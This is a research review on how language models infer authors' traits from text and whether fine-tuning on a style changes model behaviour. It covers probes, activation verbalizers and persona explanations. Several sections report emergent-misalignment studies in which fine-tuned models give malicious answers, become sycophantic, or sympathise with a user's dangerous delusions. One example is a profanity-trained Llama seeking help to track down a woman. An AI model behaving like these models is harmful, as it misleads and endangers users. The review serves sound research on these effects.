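Tests that ask a model to name a text's author could reveal more about what it infers about unfamiliar writers if researchers also examined the wrong answers. At present, a model that mistakes one Russian physicist for another gets the same score as one that names an American novelist instead. Researchers could compare writers on the same topic and check whether the people a model wrongly names share the real writer's first language, age or politics more often than chance.

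## Reading author traits from a model's activations

A model can infer something about a writer but decline to report it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) asked chatbots directly about a user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. When a chatbot named no group, it most often replied that it had no access to personal data.

A model may also be unable to report what it has inferred. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German chat messages, then asked both models whether messages came from a person or an AI. Neither labelled more than 14% of its own messages as AI. Yet Claude's confidence ratings ranked the human and AI messages fairly well, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. Simple classifiers separated human from AI texts using the activations of six open-weight models, but the models' own answers often ranked the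 texts the wrong way round.

Correct answers therefore give only a lower bound on what a model has inferred. To learn more, researchers look at the activations themselves.

### How probing works

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To probe for age, researchers collect texts by people whose ages they know and run them through the model without changing its weights. The model processes a text in successive steps called layers. At one layer, the researchers record the activations, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. They then fit a weight for each number:

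$$p(\text{young}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. If there were only two activations, 0.8 and 0.3, with weights of 2 and −1 and $b=0$, the sum would be 1.3 and the probability 79%. Llama 2 13B has 5,120 activations per token at each layer. Finally, the researchers test the probe on new texts and repeat the procedure at other layers.

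High accuracy alone means little, because the wording may give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a classifier that uses only simple inputs, such as function-word counts. The ceiling is the best score possible with the full text, since activations cannot contain more information about the writer than the text does. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

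$$U=\frac{S_{\text{probe}}-S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}}-S_{\text{floor}}}$$

Suppose function words alone give 65% accuracy for age, the best text classifier gives 77% and a probe gives 74%. The probe's improvement over function words is then three quarters of the classifier's. If function words alone gave 74%, the same probe would show no improvement over them.

The ceiling matters when researchers compare different kinds of text. In one of Garg's tests, on a statistical task, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the gap covered rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data contained less information, and the model extracted about the same share of it as before. A probe for age could similarly score lower on tweets than on blogs because tweets contain less information about age.

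Another control is to probe an untrained network with the same structure but random weights. Its activations still carry some information about the words it received, and Garg cites studies in which probes of random networks were highly accurate. Training can explain only the amount by which probes of the trained network are more accurate than probes of the random one.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels between writers, so that all of one writer's posts are labeled with another writer's age. A probe trained on these labels should do no better than chance on new writers. If it does better, some writers' texts may be in both the training and test sets. Researchers should also choose the best layer without using the test writers, or luck will inflate the result.

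None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To show that it does, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

### Age and gender in early models

*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) was an early direct test of what pretrained models learn about age and gender. It probed several versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of models that learn by filling in missing or altered words. For age, it compared Trustpilot product reviews by writers under 35 with those by writers over 45. For gender, it used text from Trustpilot, Reddit, a fitness site, and Facebook posts by public figures and members of Congress.

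The results depended strongly on the kind of text. With the larger RoBERTa model, the average F1 score for gender was 80.7 on public figures' posts but only 57.3 on posts by members of Congress, which are more formal. A second measure was the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already had the activations. It depends less on the power of the probe, and it gave similar results.

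Lauscher and colleagues found that author traits could be predicted more accurately from models pretrained on more text. They compared models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. Each increase raised the average F1 score, by 2.6, 2.0, 0.3 and 8.6 points respectively. Gains for grammar levelled off much sooner. The large final gain might come from text by more kinds of writers, because the smaller models were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, while the 30-billion-word model, the original RoBERTa, was also trained on news and web pages.

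Better general language ability did not make an author's age or gender easier to read from a model's activations. The newer DeBERTa models did much better than RoBERTa on grammar but not on age or gender. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on tasks such as question answering did not help either, and sometimes made the traits harder to read from its last layers.

Lauscher and colleagues used a grammar task for comparison rather than a baseline built on surface features of the text. Their scores therefore show that the activations contain information about age and gender, but not that this information goes beyond what counting words would reveal. The models were also very small by today's standards.

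### Information that is present but unused

Probes can give the same result for two models that perform very differently. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether two passages from scholarly papers have the same authors. The models started from the same pretrained network and had the same training data, but one compared the passages' average activations, while another compared individual tokens. The averaging model found 12% of the same-author passages within its top 20 results, and the token-matching model found 49%.

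The researchers trained probes on 10,000 passages to read features such as word length, punctuation and function-word rates. The probes did about equally well on all the models, at every layer. For example, they explained 49.6% of the variation in the rate of "the" in each model, including one not trained to recognise authors. The better model therefore made better use of this information, rather than having more of it in its activations.

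To find where each model used the information, Kulumba and colleagues took 148 sets of three passages: a reference passage, one by the same authors and one by different authors. They ran the different-author passage through the model and replaced its activations at one layer with those from the same-author passage. If the final score then favoured the same authors, they took that layer to contain the necessary information. By this criterion, the information was present from layer 10 in the averaging model and from layer 16 in the token-matching one.

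These layer numbers are hard to interpret. If the researchers replaced all the activations at a layer, as their description suggests, the later layers would receive nearly the same input as they do for the real same-author passage. The score should then recover at every layer, including the first. The poor recovery in early layers suggests that the replacement was only partial or that some other detail mattered. This problem does not affect the probe results.

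A probe can detect a writing style without detecting a trait of the author. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed Llama 3.2 3B for whether a prompt's style was one associated with women or men, and for the gender of the name at the end of the prompt. The probe scored 0.988 for style and at most 0.717 for the name, where chance is 0.50. The model's activations therefore distinguish the two styles very clearly, but this doesn't show that the model has inferred the writer's gender. The comparison with names is also uneven, because the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal from a name that appears only once.

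### Changing what a chatbot assumes about its user

Changing a model's activations can show whether information about a user affects its answers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display of what the chatbot Llama 2 Chat 13B appeared to assume about its user. They had language models play users who differed in age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which produced 13,900 conversations. They trained probes on most of these conversations and tested them on the rest.

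To change the chatbot's assumptions, the researchers trained a second set of probes and added their weights to the activations:

$$h'=h+N\,v$$

Here $v$ is the direction associated with a trait, for example high socioeconomic status, and $N$ sets the strength of the change. The researchers asked the chatbot 30 questions per trait and steered it towards two contrasting kinds of user. They then used GPT-4 to judge which answer went with which user, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

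| Trait | Accuracy of reading the trait | GPT-4 matched the answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot normally suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

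This is good evidence that changing these activations can change the answers, but weaker evidence that the chatbot infers such traits in real people, let alone from their style. The instructions for generating the conversations asked for the user's trait to show, which encourages stereotyped topics. When Garg re-examined these probes, the wording of the conversations alone predicted the traits with scores of 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes could improve on it only slightly.

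Probes give much weaker results on real conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probed Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on conversations with people who had reported their own traits. Even with two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 50, the best F1 scores were around 70. The probes did best on English proficiency, which tends to show in the language itself.

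Neplenbroek and colleagues also added questions to the conversations, such as what salary the user should ask for. Where recommendations differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by an average of $342, while recommendations in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic predicted the advice much better than the user's traits did. A strong artificial intervention can make a chatbot treat users differently, but its inferences about their traits may have little effect in ordinary use.

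### Describing activations in words

A probe can find only the traits that researchers have labelled. A natural language autoencoder instead describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description. The other, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared error between the original and the reconstruction:

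$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

A description does well if the reconstructor can use it to recover the activations. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another language model. In tests on Claude models, the reconstructor recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions still contained many false details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims.

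In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then found faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. These examples had in effect rewarded the model for guessing the user's first language. The case shows that a model can act on such a guess, though this one learned to do so from an unusual error.

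In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these descriptions reveal traits that a model fails to report. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and chose three properties that should help it predict text but that developers probably do not train chatbots to report. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

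| Property | Texts | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blogger's age | 901 posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus | 10–19, 20–29, 30 or over |
| First language | 849 essays in English | Nine languages, including Chinese, Thai, Arabic and English |
| Period of writing | 996 excerpts from books | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 |

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen about each property using 32 wordings. They gave it either the text or only descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random places in the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions under almost every wording. They conclude that Qwen encodes information about these properties that it does not use when asked directly.

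A verbalizer could describe an essay's writer even if the original model had made no guess about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions from earlier methods often reflected the verbalizer's own knowledge. They also found that activations can contain enough information to reconstruct much of the original text. A verbalizer could therefore partly recover the essay and make its own guess about the writer.

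This is a real possibility for Qwen. Its verbalizer first learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, and may have learned to comment on the writer from them. Qwen also received eight descriptions for each place in the text, up to 64 in all, and combining many noisy guesses can raise accuracy. A fair comparison would train another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions from the text itself, then have Qwen answer from the same number of them.

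Results for age were the weakest. Bazzani and Mossing improved the method in several ways, such as using activations from more layers, but neither these changes nor training beyond the first 100 steps clearly helped with age. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the posts directly, was also much worse at age than at the other two properties. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little information about age.

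That is plausible, since a single post offers far less evidence than the thousands of words per blogger used in earlier studies of this corpus. But the descriptions may also leave out information that is in the activations. Accuracy in predicting the period of writing rose and then fell during training, perhaps because the period did little to help reconstruct the activations. Training a probe to predict age from the same activations, and comparing it with a function-word baseline, would help distinguish the two explanations.

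### A proposal to measure author information in bits

All these methods test one trait at a time or depend on what a description mentions. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a proposal by the essayist Gwern, aims to measure everything a model infers about an author, including traits nobody has thought to label. The proposal relies on sparse autoencoders, which convert an activation into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as San Francisco or writing on a phone.

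Researchers would first compare texts that the same person wrote on different days in response to the same prompt, and discard the features that change from day to day. They would then compare the person's texts on different topics and keep only the features that stay active. The remaining features would be an estimate of what the model associates with that author on any topic.

Next, they would force the model to use author X's features while it predicts a text by author Y, and measure how much worse its predictions become:

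$$\text{cost}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\log_2 p(\text{text}\mid Y)-\log_2 p(\text{text}\mid X)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of characters, so the loss is in bits per character. Gwern gives 0.01 bits as a hypothetical result. The researchers could then tell the model Y's age, sex or location and see how much of the loss disappears. If telling it age and sex removed half the loss, the other half would come from other things the model had inferred.

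However, imposing the wrong author on a model would overstate the value of author inference, because a wrong assumption can hurt predictions more than a correct one helps. With the two types of writer who differ only in how often they use "the", assuming the wrong type hurts predictions about four times as much as learning the right type helps when both are equally likely. Comparing the forced model with the unmodified one would give a better idea of how much its own inferences help.

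Forcing features on a model can also make its predictions worse for reasons unrelated to authors. As controls, researchers could impose features from other texts by Y and random features of the same size. The features from Y's other texts should do little harm. Researchers would also need to assign the topics, because if a person always writes about sailing, features for sailing will be stable across their texts.

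Most of this is feasible now with an open-weight model, an existing sparse autoencoder and a forum where people post often. Texts by the same people on assigned topics would be harder to get. Sparse autoencoders can also miss features unpredictably. Gwern reports no experiment. Nor has anyone tested whether a model with an author's features held fixed would answer "Where are you from?" with its best guess about that author.

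## Testing whether training on a style changes a model's behaviour

A model's activations can show what it has inferred about a writer, but not whether training on that writer's style changes how the model behaves. To test that, researchers have to change the style of the training text while keeping its content the same. They start with texts on a neutral subject and rewrite each one in another style. They then fine-tune one copy of a model on the original texts and another on the rewritten texts, and ask both copies the same questions about unrelated subjects. If $\bar s$ is the average score of a copy's answers, for example on how authoritarian they are, the effect of the style is

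$$\text{effect}=\bar s_{\text{rewritten}}-\bar s_{\text{original}}$$

The copy trained on the rewritten texts should be compared with the copy trained on the original texts, because fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened a model's safety training. Comparing with the model before fine-tuning would count such changes as effects of style.

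### Copying a style or acquiring a disposition

A model fine-tuned on text full of swearing will probably swear, but that is only copying unless its opinions or conduct change too. Copying and disposition transfer are hard to tell apart when the answers are in the new style, because a person or model grading them may mark down a helpful answer for being rude. Researchers can avoid this by using multiple-choice questions, since a single letter has no style, or by having another model rewrite all the answers plainly before grading.

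Style can also change the rest of an answer, because a language model chooses each word based on the ones it has already written. If it has learned to begin with "Listen, idiot", a hostile continuation becomes more likely, even if the model would have answered kindly after a neutral opening. This matters in practice because the user still gets a hostile answer. But the hostility is a side effect of imitated wording, and it should shrink or disappear if researchers make both copies of the model begin with the same neutral sentence.

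### Evolution in the manner of Donald Trump

One experiment came close to this design. A researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o mini rephrase them to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. To check for political content, the researcher had GPT-4o mini rate each rephrased passage from very left-wing to very right-wing. It rated almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

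The researcher then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on three datasets: Wallace's own text, the Trump-style text, and an equal mixture of the two. The three resulting models and the original GPT-4.1 each took the political compass test ten times. In this questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with political statements. They get one score from left to right on economics and another from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

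The model trained on the Trump-style passages became significantly more authoritarian. The model trained on the mixture moved in the same direction, but less. The models' written explanations for their answers also shifted. The passages' subject is unlikely to account for the change, since they were about evolution. Copied style is also a poor explanation, because the test measures how strongly the models agree, not the wording of their answers.

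However, Trump's style is hard to separate from his attitudes. Suppose Wallace writes that less well adapted animals die out, and the paraphrase calls them "total losers". The paraphrase adds contempt for the weak without changing the facts. Rating the passages as left or right could easily fail to detect this, especially when the same model wrote them and rates them. So much has been written about Trump that GPT-4.1 may also have linked the style to him and moved towards his known views, which could not happen with an unknown person's style.

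Another objection is that the two datasets differ in author as well as style. Wallace wrote the control text and GPT-4o mini wrote the Trump-style text, and models can sometimes pass traits to one another even through meaningless data. This doesn't easily explain the direction of the change, unless GPT-4o mini is more authoritarian than GPT-4.1, at least while imitating Trump. A better control would have GPT-4o mini rephrase the same excerpts in plain modern English and in another brash style, such as a wrestling announcer's. If the announcer's style had the same effect, brashness would be a likelier cause than anything specific to Trump.

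Testing one model ten times shows only how much its answers vary between attempts. To measure how much the result varies between fine-tuning runs, the researcher would need to fine-tune several models on each dataset.

The researcher suggested that a similar effect might help explain why chatbots tend to express left-wing views, if the style their training rewards is associated with those views. The experiment did not test this.

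### Swearing

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an attempt to produce the same effect through style alone.

The experimenter asked a model to explain topics chosen at random from Wikipedia article titles, then had another model add swear words to the answers without changing the facts. Two models checked each rewritten answer and rejected those that insulted the reader, added speculation or disparaged a culture, which left about 2,000. This check for unwanted changes in meaning was more thorough than the one for the Trump-style passages. The experimenter fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the original answers and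 another on the rewritten ones, then asked both models the questions that Betley and colleagues had used.

The automatic grader gave low scores to sweary but harmless answers. Telling it to ignore profanity reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, so the experimenter read the 75 answers with the worst scores and judged only 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. The copy trained on the original answers gave no malicious answers. The effect therefore seems real, but much smaller than the automatic scores suggested. The hand grading was not blind, because the experimenter could see which answers contained swearing.

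Models trained on insecure code often sound like cartoon villains when they misbehave, whereas this one sounded like a person who swears a lot. It told a bored user to stop being feeble and explain the problem. When offered a wish, it once asked for an FBI file on The Doors, and another time for help tracking down a woman who had left, which would be dangerous in real life. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage.

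Some of this misbehaviour may come from the swear words themselves. The experimenter found that models also misbehaved when told to swear, without any fine-tuning. One proposed follow-up is to take the fine-tuned model's answers up to the first swear word and have the original model finish them. If those completions were equally hostile, fine-tuning might have changed little besides how often the model swears.

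### The tone of economics answers and food-safety advice

Graham and colleagues mainly varied content, but they also rewrote some of their datasets in a different tone. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One set favoured free markets, another favoured left-wing policies, and a third was balanced. All were in dry academic prose. An AI judge then scored the models' answers on other subjects from right to left. For each question, the shift was

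$$\Delta=\bar s_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\bar s_{\text{before}}$$

Across ten subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, the model trained on right-leaning economics moved an average of 0.19 to the right, and the one trained on left-leaning economics moved an average of 0.17 to the left. Training on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right, so comparing the left-leaning and right-leaning models with each other is safer than comparing either with the original GPT-4.1. The pattern also appeared in multiple-choice questions that needed no judge.

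These shifts are mostly evidence about the effect of content, since the two sets of answers recommend different policies. Graham and colleagues varied the tone by rewriting the answers in ChatGPT's usual style, keeping the questions, structure and content the same. Models trained on the rewritten answers shifted in similar directions, but less. An assistant's tone also reduced the shifts in a second experiment, which used answers about musical taste.

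So tone matters, but there are two possible reasons. The dry academic prose may have suggested a particular kind of economist, with opinions on other subjects. Or GPT-4.1 may have had less to learn from text in its own usual style, because it already assigned such text a high probability. Comparing models once they had learned the economics equally well would help separate these explanations.

The food-safety experiment comes closer to testing style. Graham and colleagues prepared three sets of answers to 100 questions. One was accurate and plain, one gave the same accurate content in the voice of a wellness magazine, and one was pseudoscientific and false. They fine-tuned models on these answers, and a judge then scored how credulous or wellness-minded the models' answers were on other subjects. In the table, higher scores mean more credulous answers.

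| Questions | Before fine-tuning | Accurate, plain tone | Accurate, wellness tone | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Hiring | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Control questions | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The difference between the two accurate versions is large, but part of it is probably due to copied style. The control questions were meant to be unrelated to the training, yet the wellness-tone model scored as high on them as on the health questions. The judge may have been reacting to the wellness tone.

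A second measure is harder to explain that way. Graham and colleagues gave the models messages from users with dangerous delusions and scored how much the models pushed back. GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 before fine-tuning, 0.58 after training on accurate advice in a wellness tone, and 0.10 after training on the false advice. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the mistake, while the wellness-tone model sympathised and called the user's wish for "decisive action" understandable. This change in behaviour could harm someone. But attributing the whole fall to tone would require a comparison with the model trained on the same advice in plain language.

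The wellness tone also carried meaning, because it framed food handling in terms of "clean vs. contaminated" and "pure vs. compromised", a way of thinking common in alternative medicine. Advice to wash a chopping board stays accurate when it is phrased as restoring purity, but the phrasing implies something about what dirt is and why it matters. Function words or commas could hardly imply that much. Language models wrote these datasets, so the results do not show that the styles of real economists or wellness writers would have the same effects.

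Training on a milder, ordinary dataset of 50 consultant-style answers about workplace policy moved GPT-4.1 to the left about 90% as far as training on left-leaning economics did. These answers explained individual problems in structural terms, so their effect probably came from content too. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data halved the effect of left-leaning economics. With right-leaning economics, the shift after mixing was significant on only two of ten subjects.

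### Text written by people

All the experiments described so far used text written by language models. Studies with human text are closer to pretraining, but they control content much less, and in several of them the model is told what kind of person wrote the text.

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with scores for its author's Big Five traits. The models learned to complete each post from its first five words and an instruction such as "Openness - high". The researchers then used these models to steer a larger one as it wrote 100,000 replies in everyday conversations, and trained other models on those replies.

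The instructions named the trait and its level both in training and in the final test, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to play a named personality on request, not that it picks up one from unlabelled text. Training also added little to the effect of naming the trait in the prompt. On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the trained 70B model averaged 5.0 when told it was high in a trait and 1.3 when told it was low. The untrained model averaged 5.0 and 1.6 when a single sentence told it to be that kind of person.

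Li and colleagues also showed the untrained model ten of the replies without naming the trait. Its average was then 4.1 for high levels and 2.2 for low ones, so it did infer something from the examples. But the content of the replies made the trait obvious. In one meant to show low agreeableness, the speaker rejects a friend's sympathy and help.

There is also reason to doubt the trait scores. A classifier could tell high from low scores in these posts 93.8% of the time. That is implausible for short posts with real questionnaire scores, because it is far above the accuracy that Gjurković's results for Reddit users imply. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on student essays with questionnaire labels, it was only 50% to 60% accurate. They attribute this to a small dataset and a different kind of writing.

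More likely, the classifier reached 93.8% because a program had estimated the scores from the posts. Li and colleagues took the data from the project behind *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). For blogs and tweets, that project used a program to estimate each post's trait scores from its topics, then trained a language model to reproduce the post from those scores. If the Facebook scores came from a similar program, the classifier only had to learn that program's rules.

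Vu and colleagues gave the model the scores as numbers that influence its layers. Psychologists who read the output could tell 87% of the time whether it was meant to be low, neutral or high in a trait. At high extraversion the model wrote about parties and friends, and at low extraversion about books and computers. These are differences in subject, as expected from scores based on topics. Users can set the scores to any value, so the model has learned to express whichever disposition they choose rather than acquiring one of its own.

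OpinionGPT avoids both kinds of label. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) describes it as eleven adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. Each adapter learned from a Reddit forum where people ask questions of one group, such as Germans, women or conservatives. Williams and colleagues compared ten adapters' answers to 193 World Values Survey questions with those of people from the matching groups, without naming the group in the prompt.

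The adapters came closer to people's answers on individual questions than the same base model when told to answer as a member of the group. They were slightly worse at reproducing which opinions go together, and neither method matched the human pattern. Training on a group's writing can therefore move a model towards the group's opinions. But people in a forum for questions to conservatives often state conservative opinions, so the adapters could have learned these opinions directly rather than from the style. Testing the effect of style would require training on the same people's posts about subjects such as bicycle repair, and comparing groups that discuss the same repairs.

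A small student study trained models on people's choices between chatbot answers instead of on their prose. People in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico had rated the answers in conversations on neutral subjects. For each country, the students trained a copy of a very small model on about 600 pairs of answers, rewarding it for preferring the answers those raters preferred. They then compared its opinions with survey results from each country. The American and British models matched their own country's opinions slightly better than those of the other countries, and the Chilean and Mexican models slightly worse, but none of these differences was reliable. Because chatbots had written the answers, the results are evidence about raters' preferences, not their writing style.

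### The persona explanation

Many of these results fit the idea that a model learns a variety of personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning can make some of them more prominent. Anthropic's persona selection model is one version of this idea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes another for models trained on bad advice. On this account, training strengthens a persona that gives bad advice because that persona makes the training answers more probable, and the model also picks up the persona's other habits.

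The idea resembles the updating of odds in author inference. In a simplified version, training changes the balance between two personas, A and B, according to how probable each makes the training text:

$$\frac{w'_A}{w'_B}=\frac{w_A}{w_B}\times\prod_{i}\frac{p(\text{text}_i\mid A)}{p(\text{text}_i\mid B)}$$

Suppose a blustering persona starts with odds of 1 to 999 against the polite assistant, and each training passage is twice as probable from the blusterer. After ten passages, the odds are about even. Real fine-tuning may not follow this rule, because a model could also learn the bluster as a separate habit without changing the assistant's opinions. The central question is whether training more easily produces this narrow change or the broad change of persona. Graham and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the broad change was easier with harmful training data.

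The best evidence for personas comes from models' activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled harmful behaviour. The most important was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models improved their behaviour. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm or understatement, so the model appears to use some of the same features for tone and conduct.

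Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the advice, but not the style. They also fine-tuned models on harmless human-written text, and GPT-4o showed only slight misalignment and some incoherence after five to ten training steps. This gives little reason to expect ordinary human prose to change a model's behaviour dramatically, although their measure covered malice and illegality, not subtler dispositions such as worry or conservatism.

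An experiment with bird names suggests that word choice can be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer with nineteenth-century bird names, after which it behaved in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. An old name and a modern one can refer to the same bird, so the training text made few claims about the world. But archaic names are strong evidence of when a writer lived. A slightly higher rate of "the" is far weaker evidence about a writer, so the formula above would give it a correspondingly smaller effect.

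Training on opinions can also change a model's behaviour. According to *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in music and architecture. The model could have associated those tastes with a persona that behaves badly. However, the training text stated the tastes openly, so the experiment didn't test the effect of style.

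If the persona explanation is right, a model may acquire the dispositions that readers associate with a style instead of those its writers have. These can differ a great deal. For example, swearing is linked to disagreeableness much more strongly in observers' ratings than in people's ratings of themselves. A model could learn the stronger association from novels and arguments in which rude people swear. The sweary Llama's hostility would then reflect a stereotype. This would be disposition transfer in a weak sense at best, especially since no person wrote the model's training text.

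### Can the persona explanation predict anything?

Persona explanations are easy to fit to results after the fact. For example, Graham and colleagues trained a model to appreciate classical music, and it moved to the right on some subjects and to the left on the environment. They suggest that a snobbish music professor would not be consistently left-wing or right-wing. That is reasonable, but they probably would not have doubted the persona explanation if the model had moved consistently to the right.

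Some of their other results fit it poorly. After right-leaning economics training, GPT-4.1 was more likely to choose right over left at a fork in the road, clockwise over anticlockwise, and starboard over port. Conservative economics gives no reason to prefer these directions, so associations between words must explain part of the shift. The same model's score for extreme right-wing views rose from 0.09 to 0.28, but its score for extreme left-wing views rose by about as much, from 0.11 to 0.31. Fine-tuning may therefore have weakened the model's restraint as well as changing its politics.

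Three papers from late 2026 tested how predictable such effects are. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured the same behaviour on others. After converting each rate with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, they found roughly a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

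For example, if $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions will give unsafe answers to 31% of home repair questions. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the home repair rate rises to 50%. Results from different models and training settings fell close to the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results of a model they had left out when fitting the line, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice.

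This regularity fits the idea that training strengthens one underlying persona, but it would also appear if models learned to give unsafe advice on every subject. Using the line requires a measurement from the trained model, so developers can't use it to identify risky datasets before training. The line also relates the same behaviour across subjects, while disposition transfer is a less direct effect, in which training on a way of writing changes a model's opinions or choices.

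*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona that influences all its answers, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. It uses measurements taken before training to predict how widely the training will affect behaviour. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should affect behaviour everywhere, while training under one that evokes a very different persona should affect it mainly under that prompt.

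Researchers trained 120 models on four behaviours, including the habit of mentioning goblins, under 15 prompts. Before training, they measured how far the activations under each prompt were from the default. The greater the distance, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, which accounts for about half and a third of the variation, respectively.

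Zhao and colleagues also intervened directly by first training a model to answer under a playful prompt as it did by default, then training it to be sycophantic under that prompt. The sycophancy rate had been 26 percentage points higher under the playful prompt than under others, and this gap fell to 5.6 points. Training the model to answer under the playful prompt as other, unrelated personas would also reduced the gap, to between 11 and 14 points. This training had also moved the model's answers under the playful prompt closer to its default ones, which fits the hypothesis, but any extra training might have had some effect.

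Under this model, a label such as "high neuroticism" in the prompt, as in BIG5-CHAT, could keep what a language model learns tied to that label, whereas the same posts without a label might affect its default persona. Researchers could test this by training one model on a set of posts with labels and another on the same posts without them, then asking both models questions that mention no trait.

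Economics answers in an assistant tone, the closest to GPT-4.1's usual style, had the smallest effect on other subjects. This result and Zhao and colleagues' finding can both be true, although it seems to contradict the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues varied the prompt before the answer, which may determine where a change applies, while Graham and colleagues varied the answer, which may determine how large the change is. But if closeness to the default can either strengthen or weaken an effect, researchers need to say before the experiment which they expect.

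Even a successful prediction might hold for only one model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied how a model's answers change when a prompt gives it attributes such as age or risk tolerance. In some models, they could predict how training had changed these effects on new questions. Patterns found in one model added little to their predictions of another model's answers. They assigned the attributes through prompts, not fine-tuning, but the effects of training on a style could also differ between models. One model might associate bluster with authoritarian politics, and another only with exclamation marks.

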